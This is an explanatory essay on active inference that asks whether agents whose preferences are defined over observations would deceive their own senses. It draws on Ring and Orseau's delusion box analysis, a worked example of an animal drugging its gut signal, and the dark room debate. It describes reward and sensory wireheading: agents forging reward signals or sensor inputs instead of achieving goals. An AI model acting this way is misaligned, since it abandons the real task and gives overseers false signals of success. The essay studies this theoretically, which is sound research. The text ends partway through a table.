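# Preferences over observations and preferences over world states in active inference: would the agent deceive its own senses?

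## How active inference represents what an agent wants

Active inference is a theory of how brains and other agents perceive the world and decide what to do. Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed it in neuroscience, and its uses have since spread. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), a mathematical synthesis of the theory, lists simulations of reading, eye movements, addictive choices and play in the video game Doom. Active inference represents an agent's goal as a probability distribution, whereas economics uses a utility function and machine learning uses a reward. The agent's expectations are biased toward what it prefers, and it acts to make them come true. The distribution is usually over the agent's observations, meaning what its senses deliver.

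A household thermometer shows why defining preferences over observations could matter. Suppose someone in a cold room wants the thermometer to read 21 °C. They can light the stove, or they can close a hand around the bulb, which raises the reading but leaves the room cold. Holding the bulb takes less effort and satisfies someone who wanted only the reading, but it does nothing for someone who wanted a warm room. An active inference agent is in this position with all its senses, since it knows the temperature of things, including its own body, only through its receptors. Whether goals about receptor signals give it a reason to tamper with the receptors depends on what exactly the goal is a distribution over, and on what else the agent is trying to achieve when it picks a plan.

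### The agent's model and what it does with it

Active inference separates observations from hidden states, which are conditions of the world or body that the agent cannot read directly and has to infer. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent sensing a heat source, where the warmth it feels is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state.

The agent connects hidden states to observations with a generative model, a probabilistic account of how states change and produce observations. The most important part here is the likelihood, often called the A matrix, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Transition probabilities (the B matrix) give the chance of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a further set gives the probability of starting in each state. The agent plans with this model, which may be wrong.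 Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish the model from the generative process, which determines how the environment actually moves between states and produces observations.

In a toy version of the thermometer example, the room is either warm or cold, the reading is either high or low, and the agent's likelihood gives the correct reading a probability of 0.9. The heater has been off, so the agent thinks the room is cold with probability 0.9. Then the thermometer reads high. Under the agent's model, the probability of a high reading was only 0.18, with 0.09 from a warm room read correctly and 0.09 from a cold room misread. By Bayes's rule, the agent should now think the room is equally likely to be warm or cold.

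In realistic models exact Bayesian updating is too expensive, because it requires a sum over every possible hidden state. The agent instead adjusts an approximate belief, Q(s), until it has made a quantity called variational free energy as small as it can:

F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E( ln P(o|s) )

Here o is the observation, s the hidden state, P the generative model, and E an average over the agent's beliefs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The first term measures how far the agent's belief has moved from what it believed beforehand, and the second measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. F also equals the gap between Q(s) and the exact Bayesian answer, plus the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o). Surprise does not depend on Q(s), so adjusting Q(s) to lower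 F narrows the gap. In the toy case the best belief is the even-odds one, where F reaches its minimum of −ln 0.18, about 1.71.

In active inference, perception changes the agent's belief but not its current sensory reading. To change future readings, the agent has to act, and to choose an action it needs a way to score plans.

### Expected free energy

A plan, called a "policy" in the literature, is a sequence of actions. For each plan π, the agent runs its model forward from its current beliefs to predict the hidden states, Q(s|π), and the observations, Q(o|π), that would follow. It compares these predictions with a target distribution T, which encodes what it wants, to get a score called the expected free energy, G. The agent gives the highest probability to the plan with the lowest G. G has several forms in the literature, and the differences between them are important for the question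 of tampering.

The form most relevant here is risk over observations plus ambiguity:

G = KL( Q(o|π) ‖ T(o) ) + E( H( P(o|s) ) )

Risk is the divergence between the observations the plan is likely to bring and the ones the agent prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (the entropy, H) that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the plan leads to. A plan has low ambiguity if it leads to states where the senses are informative. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark.

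Risk over states plus ambiguity keeps the ambiguity term and moves the comparison to the hidden states:

G = KL( Q(s|π) ‖ T(s) ) + E( H( P(o|s) ) )

The agent now measures how far the predicted state of the world is from the state it wants, where "the world" means the world as its model describes it.

Finally, one can write G as negative information gain minus pragmatic value:

G = − E( KL( Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) ) − E( ln T(o) )

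Information gain is how much the plan's observations are likely to change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Pragmatic value is the expected log probability of those observations under the agent's preferences. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, describes the pragmatic part as expected surprise measured against the goal, and points out that it is ordinary expected utility in another notation. Set the utility of an observation equal to the logarithm of its target probability, and an agent that minimises this part alone is maximising expected utility. Nothing is lost in the translation, since any bounded utility over observations can be written this way up to a constant. What the utility maximiser lacks is a direct appetite for information. (Fuller versions of G also reward the agent for learning the parameters of its own model.)

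### When the forms agree

For every plan, risk over observations plus ambiguity exactly equals the negative sum of information gain and pragmatic value. By Bayes's rule, an observation raises the probability of a state by the same factor as the state raises the probability of the observation, provided both are computed within one model. Information gain is therefore the entropy of the predicted observations minus ambiguity. If we add pragmatic value and reverse the sign, the entropy and pragmatic value combine into risk over observations, and ambiguity remains.

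Risk over states is a different matter. If the target uses the same likelihood as the model, then

risk over states = risk over observations + E( KL( Q(s|o,π) ‖ T(s|o) ) )

The extra term compares the beliefs the agent would hold after each observation with the beliefs it would hold had it started from its target. Da Costa and colleagues assume that this term is close to zero and swap one risk for the other. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, are stricter. A divergence cannot be negative, so for them the state form is an upper bound on the observation form. (It also equals a fourth form in the literature, built from the entropy of the predicted states and an "expected energy".)

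Numbers for the toy room make the relation easier to see. Suppose the agent wants the room warm with probability 0.95. Passed through a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, this becomes a target of 0.86 for a high reading. With the heater on, the agent predicts a warm room with probability 0.8; with it off, 0.1. In natural logarithms:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.050 | 1.168 |
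| Risk over states | 0.140 | 2.376 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Information gain | 0.248 | 0.146 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.623 | −1.639 |
| G, from risk over observations | 0.375 | 1.493 |
| G, from information gain and pragmatic value | 0.375 | 1.493 |
| G, from risk over states | 0.465 | 2.701 |

Every form favours the heater, but risk over states is larger than risk over observations in both columns because the thermometer is noisy, so its readings distinguish a good room from a bad one less sharply than the actual temperatures do.

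The gap closes when the likelihood is lossless, meaning that each hidden state produces its own distinct observation. A single observation then identifies the agent's state, whatever the agent believed or wanted beforehand, and all the forms coincide. Champion and colleagues report that Friston and colleagues derived the same result from physics in 2023, for systems whose random fluctuations are vanishingly small. Outside that special case, the two risks are different objectives, and an upper bound need not rank two plans in the same order as the quantity it bounds. The paper leaves open whether agents behave differently under the two risks.

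A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives the form with preferences over states from the assumption that the agent will at some point reach its preferred distribution of states. Champion and colleagues found no comparable derivation for the form with preferences over observations, which is justified by the plausibility of its terms. But if we take the state form as the definition, the version with information gain and pragmatic value no longer follows from it.

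### Why the target is called a prior

Most of the literature calls T the agent's "prior preferences", although in ordinary Bayesian usage a prior is a belief held before the evidence comes in, not a desire. The name comes from the theory's first way of representing goals, in which the generative model itself has an optimism bias. The model overstates the probability of preferred sensations, which makes the actions that lead to them more plausible. Wanting something is then the same as expecting it, so an agent that avoids surprise pursues its goals. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of deep-learning versions of the theory, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) repeat a common comparison of such an agent to a "crooked scientist" who looks for evidence that will confirm a biased hypothesis.

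Writing the target as P(o) is confusing because P(o) already stood for the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives an observation after averaging over all hidden states. In the toy room with the heater off, a high reading has a marginal likelihood of 0.18 but a probability of 0.86 in the target. The first number is a forecast and the second is a goal, so they can differ without either being a mistake. Champion and colleagues complain that older papers wrote both as P(o), and they quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston that explicitly equates the two.

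They also prove that the confusion can do damage. If the model and the target share both their likelihood, P(o|s), and their posterior, P(s|o), then applying Bayes's rule to each and cancelling the likelihoods shows that, for any given observation, the model's prior over states is proportional to the target over states. Since both must sum to one, they are identical. An agent that wants a warm room with probability 0.95 would therefore have to believe, before looking, that the room is warm with probability 0.95, and so would have no reason to turn on the heater.

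Champion and colleagues therefore propose taking preferences out of the generative model and treating them as a separate target distribution that shares only the likelihood with it. Levine gives a quicker argument for some such separation. If the agent's own prediction served as the goal, an agent minimising expected surprise would head for the most predictable place, a dark and quiet room. There may be an exception in the physics version of the theory, where a system's preferences are the steady state to which it returns. The marginal likelihood and the target might be equal for a system already in that state, but Champion and colleagues reply that an agent is not always in it.

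The designer normally fixes the target in advance, and how it is specified affects what the agent does. Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it out, and they vary whether the agent also receives intermediate goals. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes to reach the far corner of a three-by-three grid. All ten agents with both hard and intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals failed more often, though they learned more about how the grid worked.

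### Where the preferences usually sit

The mathematics allows the target to be placed on either observations or world states, and Da Costa and colleagues give the formula for each. As of 2020, the standard code for simulating these agents, part of the SPM package that the London group distributes, followed the convention of placing preferences on observations. It multiplied the predicted states by the likelihood to get predicted observations, then compared those with the preferred ones.

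There are practical reasons to define preferences over observations. Observations are available from the start, whereas preferences over states require a finished model that already contains the right states. An agent that is still learning what states there are cannot easily be told which to prefer, and when a neural network learns the states, a designer may be unable to say which of them corresponds to "warm room". Champion and colleagues make both points, but they judge state preferences the safer choice when an agent needs both kinds, because the likelihood allows only some observation preferences to be consistent with any state preferences.

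Torresan and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that places the target over observations when the environment is partially observed, and over states when it is fully observed, for instance when the observation is the state. By the result on lossless likelihoods, the two placements are equivalent in the fully observed case, so the choice is harmless there. Awkwardly, the rule puts preferences on observations in the other case, where a reading may not match the condition behind it.

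Mazzaglia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that implementations of artificial agents had rarely used preferences over observations, because a target camera image, for example, is hard to match. Torresan and colleagues, however, report that researchers commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires when they put these agents into environments built for reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward). These claims are compatible if the first concerns whole sensory scenes and the second a single channel. An agent that desires a reward signal still has a goal defined over its observations, though a rather narrow one.

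In research on artificial agents, the sensory form of wireheading means getting preferred observations by altering the senses or their signals instead of the conditions the senses normally detect. A delusion box is a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

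## The case that wanting observations invites self-deception

The hand around the thermometer bulb is a crude delusion box. Ring and Orseau formalised the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) and asked which kinds of agent would use such a device if they had one. The paper is not about active inference. Its agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could produce and picks the action with the highest expected value across all of them. No real machine could run AIXI, but Ring and Orseau use agents of this type because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so if such an agent deludes itself, the cause is not bad planning.

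### An environment with a box in it

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the ordinary world, and the delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation, oᵉ. The box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

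The agent chooses d through its actions, each of which combines a program for the box to run at that step with an ordinary action directed at the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace that program with one that edits a single number, or with one that ignores the inner environment and outputs the same picture every time. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to the altered observations.

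Several assumptions make the box attractive. Programming it costs nothing, since the agent still gets to act on the world in the same step. The agent does not know from the start that its actions split in this way, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe in the box as firmly as each argument needs. The agent is also immortal, so it loses nothing by neglecting the world outside. (The second half of the paper drops immortality, and there the reward-seeking agent comes to behave like one that only wants to survive.)

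### What four agents do with the box

Ring and Orseau's agents all choose actions in the same way and differ only in what earns them utility and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What earns utility | Which future steps count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of the observation | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
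| Goal-seeking | A single point, when the sequence of observations meets the goal | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | A point for each observation it predicts correctly | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments, weighted by how probable they were | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent is the simplest case. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. It only needs to be sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it would earn without the box in a world that has one. If it uses the box, its expected reward per step is at least P. If it does not, its expected reward is at most P·r + (1 − P), where the second term generously assumes perfect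 reward in every world that has no box. Using the box is therefore better once

P > P·r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

With r at 0.5, the agent will turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. With r at 0.9, it might not do so until it is 91 percent sure. An agent that does well honestly has less to gain from the box, and one that earns perfect reward honestly has no reason to switch.

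The agent switches at the threshold at the latest, and could easily switch sooner. Suppose honest behaviour earns r on average whether or not there is a box, and trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Then the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, so for r = 0.5 it switches once P passes one half rather than two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds as soon as it receives the right string of observations, whatever their source. Ring and Orseau compare n, the length of the shortest string that satisfies the goal, with L, the number of actions the agent would need to achieve the goal in the inner environment. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. If n is 3 and L is 10, the threshold is 1/128. This agent is easier to tempt than the reward-seeker because it discounts delay so steeply. If L equals n, however, the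 threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

The argument about the prediction-seeking agent starts from the number of mistakes a good predictor makes before it settles on the right account of its environment, which is small for environments it thought likely beforehand and large for unlikely ones. It is more probable that the agent's environment has a delusion box than that the agent is in one particular environment with a box, because the general claim includes the particular one. So the agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that there is a box than to learn how the world outside it works. As soon as it gives more than half its probability to environments with a box, it programs the box to print a predictable sequence, makes no more errors, and never finishes learning about the world that had caused them.

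The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the opposite of this. It gains utility by shrinking the set of environments that could still be the true one, so an observation it can predict, such as one it has written for itself, gives it no utility. Playing with the box can at most tell it that its environment contains a box, which is true of many environments. To rule out more of them, it needs observations from the inner environment, which a forgery would block.

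Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The wording matters most for the knowledge-seeker. They claim only that the optimal version of this agent, which already has full knowledge of how its environment works, "will not consistently use" the box, so it may still use it occasionally. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, and their conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence relies on that expectation. Their results for the other three agents are better supported. For the reward-seeker in particular, the argument needs little more than the observation that an agent can raise its reward more easily by writing the number itself than by earning it.

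The agents also differ in how much of the world they stop seeing. The reward-seeker only has to forge its reward and can still observe everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the inner environment's output with values they choose, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the box to human drug use, and they think the comparison fits the blinded agents better because the reward-seeker can still reason and receive information. Each agent is correctly maximising its utility function, and the fault is the designer's for assuming that only doing the task would produce high utility.

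### Active inference contains both kinds of agent

Pragmatic value makes an active inference agent resemble the goal-seeker, because both are scored only on their observations, not on what causes them. The goal-seeker can achieve its goal only once, whereas observation preferences are graded and apply at every step, but these differences don't affect the argument. A plan that produces preferred observations by changing the signal gets as much pragmatic value as one that produces them by changing the world.

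The reward-seeker also has a counterpart in agents whose preferred observation is a high reward signal, a design that Mazzaglia and colleagues describe as a way around the difficulty of specifying preferences. The delusion box affects these agents exactly as it affects the reward-seeker. The prediction-seeker corresponds to an agent that has no separate target and simply avoids surprise. Levine expects such an agent to end up in a dark, quiet room, but the box would let it observe darkness and quiet without going there.

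Information gain corresponds to the knowledge-seeker, but the 2011 version of that agent matches it only in deterministic worlds. The 2011 agent picks actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. In a deterministic world, an unpredictable observation always rules something out, so the agent gains knowledge by seeking surprise. In a noisy world it may not, because a fair coin stays unpredictable forever but the agent learns nothing from it after the first few tosses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) separates entropy-seeking agents, which are distracted by noise, from information-seeking agents, which maximise the expected change in their beliefs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in the AIXI family, lists two entropy-seeking designs that generally fail in noisy environments, and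 an information-seeking design that Orseau proved in 2014 to be optimal in the long run in general environments.

Active inference belongs with the information-seeking version, because its information gain subtracts ambiguity, so pure noise offers the agent no information gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which describes active inference and several kinds of curiosity in a single notation, defines knowledge-seeking as the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs about its environment before and after it acts and sees the result. These beliefs are about which environment the agent is in, so the closest counterpart in active inference is the reward for learning the parameters of the agent's own model. Information gain about the current hidden state has the same form but covers only that state.

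Ring and Orseau's results therefore apply only partly to active inference. They gave each agent one motive, whereas an active inference agent adds two of those motives together. Pragmatic value gives it a reason to use the box, and information gain gives it a reason not to, at least when the box provides no new information. Its choice depends on the sizes of the two terms in the situation it faces.

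### The crooked scientist

Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, compare information gain, which they call epistemic value, to the work of an honest scientist who runs experiments to verify or refute hypotheses. The crooked scientist, who looks for evidence to confirm a biased hypothesis, stands for the preference term alone, and the biased hypothesis stands for the agent's preferences.

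They take the image from Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, which does not use it as a criticism. Bruineberg and colleagues argue against the view that the brain works like a scientist testing hypotheses about the outside world. They argue that a brain that did so impartially would not keep its owner alive. If the brain is a scientist at all, it has staked everything on the theory that "I am alive". It denies rival theories a fair chance, decides on the result in advance and manipulates the experiment until it gets that result. They add that no other sort of scientist could survive in a changeable world.

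Their examples involve honest manipulation. A person whose temperature is 39.8 °C would not live long by coming to expect 39.8 °C, so the person goes to the doctor. Someone who is too hot takes a cold shower. Each action changes the body, which then changes what the person senses. But a crooked scientist can get the desired result either by interfering with the thing under study, as the cold shower does, or by interfering with the instrument, for instance by numbing the receptors that report the heat. Both yield the reading that the theory predicted. If the score depends only on how well the predicted readings match the preferred ones, the choice between them depends on which is more reliable and which is more informative.

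Bruineberg and colleagues have reason to think that the second kind of self-deception is not available to an organism, because the surprise they think matters is relative to what the body needs rather than what its sensors report. Their reply appeals to survival and depends on a condition outside the agent's own scoring of plans.

### A picture of a cup

In the AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, host Daniel Filan put the problem in everyday terms to Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group. Kulveit had explained how action works in active inference, using the example of a person who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea. Because they aren't holding one yet, there is an error between their prediction and what they sense. They can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup.

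Filan pointed out a third way. Suppose there is a picture of his hand holding the cup next to the real cup. If he predicts seeing his hand around a cup, he can make the prediction come true by looking at the picture. He called this "the wrong way to minimize prediction error" but asked what in the theory rules it out.

Kulveit answered that such pictures are rare in practice, and that a static one would not fit with the rest of a person's model of the world. But he also described the rubber hand experiments, in which the experimenter hides a person's real hand, places a rubber one in view and strokes both at the same time. Many people begin to treat the rubber hand as their own and flinch when someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit concluded that the system may not be very hard to fool when the different senses agree, and that people might fall into "wireheading traps" more often if convincing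 fakes were easy to make.

Filan replied that he was asking what makes people send the error to their muscles and not their eyes, rather than whether such pictures exist. When a knife comes toward the rubber hand, he said, people tense their muscles instead of looking at a safer hand. Kulveit agreed that there is a difference and placed it at the edge of the body, where muscles can change to match a prediction but photoreceptors can only signal the light they receive.

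This is a reasonable account of how muscles differ from eyes, but it does not explain why the agent would pick up the cup instead of looking at the picture. Muscles also turn the eyes, so both are plans for movement, and an agent whose preferences cover only its visual field would predict the same preferred image from either. In practice, a person holding a cup also feels its weight and warmth, so preferences over touch as well as sight would rule out the picture. They would not rule out a forgery that supplied the touch too, and the rubber hand shows that a fairly simple forgery can be quite convincing. Kulveit's defence therefore depends on the claim that good forgeries are rare. That is a claim about human surroundings, and it would give little comfort about an agent with write access to its own inputs.

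*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a January 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes an agent with that kind of access. The agent is Clippy, a familiar imaginary AI whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips. Clippy knows the world only through its own internal states, so it might represent its goal as observing as many paperclips as possible. The author asks what would then stop Clippy from connecting its sensors to a simulator that takes few resources to run and produces an endless stream of fictional paperclips.

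The author argues that good fixed priors from evolution are not a sufficient answer, because people are often unsure what they want, and proposes that this uncertainty protects them from self-deception. For example, Alice wants to be a success but avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel like a failure. If she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and suspects the friend would look down on her for not trying, she may apply after all. Her two conflicting preferences about what she perceives would then lead to a better result in the world than a preference only for feeling successful, or a safe application, would have. The author models this by having the agent draw, for each action, one of several sets of preferences to satisfy.

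This makes forgery harder but doesn't remove the reason for it. Alice's second preference is still about what she perceives of her friend's opinion, and a simulator that can show her paperclips could presumably show her an admiring friend too. The protection depends on how many separate signals an agent would have to forge at once, so it fails against anything like Ring and Orseau's box, which rewrites the entire observation. The author presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs formalising and admits to knowing only part of the active inference literature. One commenter replied that the theory treats only the deepest preferences, such as those for body temperature, as fixed. Another thought people cheat themselves in this way quite often. The author agreed, and said the puzzle was why they don't do it to the point of death.

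### A worked example: forage or take a drug

In this constructed example, an animal is either fed or hungry, and it can observe its stomach only through a gut signal that reads Full or Empty. Its preferences assign probability 0.9 to reading Full and 0.1 to reading Empty.

The animal has two plans, foraging and taking a drug. Foraging leaves it fed with probability 0.7 and hungry otherwise, and the gut signal is accurate in both cases. The drug leaves it hungry but makes the signal read Full whatever the state of its stomach. The animal's model needs a second hidden state to represent the drug, besides fed or hungry. This sensor state is whether the gut signal is accurate or altered. Assume the model is correct, so the animal knows exactly what the drug does.

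Under the standard form of expected free energy, risk over observations plus ambiguity, the scores in nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms) are:

| | Forage | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being fed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Probability of reading Full | 0.7 | 1 |
| Risk over observations | 0.154 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.154 | 0.105 |

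The risk of foraging is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), which is about 0.154. The risk of the drug is ln(1/0.9), about 0.105. Ambiguity is zero for both plans, because the state of the stomach determines the reading when the signal is accurate, and the reading is always Full when the drug has altered the signal. The animal therefore takes the drug and stays hungry.

The bottom four rows of the table do not depend on the first. The probability of being fed affects the score only through the readings it leads to, and the drug breaks the connection between being fed and those readings. If foraging always succeeded, the animal would be certain to be fed and certain to read Full, and its score would be 0.105. The drug gives the same score even if the animal's stomach is empty.

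The animal is not fooled either. Before it takes the drug, it knows that the plan will leave it hungry. Afterwards it reads Full, but it still believes that it is hungry, because under its model an altered signal reads Full whatever the state of its stomach, so the reading is no evidence. Ring and Orseau's agents likewise know what they have told the box to print. The title of Ring and Orseau's paper mentions delusion, but these agents corrupt their input, while their beliefs about the world can remain accurate throughout. The plan works because those beliefs are accurate.

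As with the reward-seeker's threshold, the animal's choice depends on how likely foraging is to succeed. With these preferences, foraging is better than the drug when its chance of success is above about 74 percent, except that the two tie when success is certain. Below that threshold, the drug is better. The same animal would therefore leave the drug alone when food was plentiful and take it when food became scarce.

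The best drug is the crudest one, which makes the signal read Full every time. A drug that made it read Full at random nine times in ten would reproduce the preferred distribution exactly, so its risk over observations would be zero. But the reading would then be uncertain even to an animal that knew the state of its stomach, which adds 0.325 nats of ambiguity and makes this drug worse than both the constant one and foraging. When a signal carries no information, the score depends only on how strongly the animal prefers what it reads, so the best drug always produces the favourite reading. Its score is −ln of the probability that the animal's preferred distribution gives to that reading, here −ln 0.9.

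The drug's expected free energy is lower by only 0.048 nats. In Parr and Friston's formulation, the probability of a plan is proportional to the exponential of minus its expected free energy, if the agent has no other reason to favour one plan. An animal that sampled its plans from that distribution would take the drug about 51 percent of the time, which is only a slight preference. The margin grows if the animal's preference for Full is sharper than 0.9, and the ranking reverses if its preference is defined over being fed instead of over reading Full.

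## The reply from fixed priors, the body and survival

The animal that takes the drug observes Full until it starves. Most real animals eat instead, although they too know the state of their stomachs only through signals. Defenders of active inference explain this with an argument they developed in reply to an older objection, the dark room problem. The objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing surprising ever happens in one.

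### The dark room problem

People seem to have raised this objection as soon as they heard of the theory. The LessWrong post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes an early paper, *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, which says friends and colleagues "invariably respond" that the theory means they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. For an agent that wants only predictable observations, closing its eyes is sensory wireheading, but the later debate was almost entirely about the dark room.

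*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that surprise depends on how an agent assigns probabilities to what it senses. If the agent bases them on how often it receives each raw sensation, it does best to shut out its senses or move to the least stimulating place nearby. If it bases them on its interpretation of the scene, it need not sit in the dark, but then the interpretation explains its behaviour, and the instruction to minimise surprise does not account for where the interpretation came from.

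Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. He distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, from H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with model m. A dark room minimises H(s), but it minimises H(s|m) only for an agent whose model predicts dark rooms.

Suppose an agent's model gives one favourite scene a probability of 0.28, seven other ordinary scenes 0.1 each, and a dark, silent room the remaining 0.02. If each scene turns up as often as the model expects, the agent's average surprise is 2.05 nats. In the dark room, H(s) is zero because nothing varies, but every moment has a surprise of −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats, so the agent leaves.

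On this account, some animals should like the dark, as some do. Friston mentions troglophiles, animals that evolved to live in caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar exception for bats. Friston says that evolution and experience tune expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of what natural selection may have built in.

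Thornton objects with a counterexample that bears directly on tampering. He imagines four camera robots meant to film a football match, each of which minimises surprise but assigns probabilities differently. One robot, which treats untextured patches of colour as improbable, wanders around the stadium until it finds a back room with a tartan flag, which gives it the least surprising picture it can get. Friston answers that only one of the possible robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select that one. Clark then asks what determines the robots' job and the period over which to compare them. Friston replies that the job is to minimise free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less".

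By that standard, the robot in the back room does its job well until its battery runs out. Only someone who wanted the match filmed would say it had failed, and if somebody kept the battery charged, it could look at the flag indefinitely.

### Does expecting to leave explain leaving?

In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. They first reject the obvious reply that anyone in a dark room would get hungry and leave. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they note that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets worse until the person dies. A person could therefore predict hunger without having a reason to end it.

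They agree that we would leave a dark room if, as Friston suggests, we predict things about ourselves, including that we don't linger in dark rooms. But they worry that this idea explains too much. On this account, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky attacked as either false or trivially true.

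A useful defence has to show that ordinary expectations about food and warmth already give the animal a reason not to take the drug. If the model also included an expectation that the animal doesn't take drugs, the animal would abstain, but only because someone had written the desired conclusion into its preferences.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) study the problem with a simulated agent and blame it mainly on the old assumption that agents carry accurate models of the world. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) contrasts such models with "action-oriented" ones, which are built from the agent's own perspective and can be rough approximations or simple links between sensing and moving. A model this sparse might protect an agent from planned tampering, because an agent that does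 not represent its sensors cannot score a plan to alter them. But the agent would also be easy to fool. If such an animal ate the drug by accident, its model would record the drug as something that makes the gut signal read Full, and the animal could not tell it from food.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the predictions that drive action are optimistic in a principled way. An animal's model may keep predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the mismatch with its actual glucose readings makes the animal forage. They explain the balance between acting and giving up in terms of precision, the confidence assigned to a prediction. When evidence contradicts a prediction, the agent revises it if it is imprecise, but changes the world to fit it if it is precise. A child who believes she is gifted at maths will revise that belief if she finds she isn't,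 but some of the homeostatic predictions that keep the body in its normal range are innately precise.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues support this reply in *Curious Inferences*. They add that an agent minimising surprise over a long period must also reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if that means more surprise now. This is an argument from curiosity, because it relies on the information gain in expected free energy. But their point about long periods also matters for the body, because the harm from ignoring hunger comes later.

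Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. The occupant of this "Homeostatic Room" has the right blood sugar, hydration and temperature, so an agent that expects only those things should be content, yet most people would still want to leave. If people also expect friends and hikes, then what counts as optimistic depends on what each person wants, and an ascetic would be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that optimism brings desires back into a theory that had claimed to do without them.

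They also describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfil themselves, this prediction should make the person drink more. Champion and colleagues propose separating the target from the forecast, which handles this case because the person forecasts drinking but prefers sobriety. The proposal has the drawback that Sun and Firestone identify, because a target distribution distinct from any forecast is a desire expressed as a probability distribution.

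### Replacing the room with a box

An agent with rich expectations leaves the dark room because the room lacks the signals the agent expects, but a delusion box can supply them. If the agent in the numerical example set its box to show the favourite scene without interruption, its average surprise would be −ln 0.28, or 1.27 nats, compared with 2.05 for ordinary life and 3.91 for the dark room. No way of living could bring the average below 1.27, because −ln P(o) is lowest for the most probable observation.

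Saying that organisms expect change does not help much. A model that expects change assigns probabilities to sequences of scenes, so a frozen picture scores badly, but the box can run any program and could play the most probable sequence as a film. Real life compares better under expected free energy than under average surprise. With no ambiguity, a life that matched the agent's preferences exactly would score zero and beat the frozen scene, which scores 1.27. The frozen scene would still beat any life that fell far enough short of the preferences, just as the drug becomes the better plan for the foraging animal when food is scarce.

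According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, prior preferences solve the dark room problem because agents with the right sort of model "will, in acting, obtain the sensory evidence they expect". An agent with a delusion box also obtains the evidence it expects.

The Homeostatic Room looks like a delusion box, but it is close to the opposite, since the drip really does feed its occupant:

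| Setting | Expected sights and sounds | Expected signals from the body | Body actually kept alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | No | No, once hunger begins | No |
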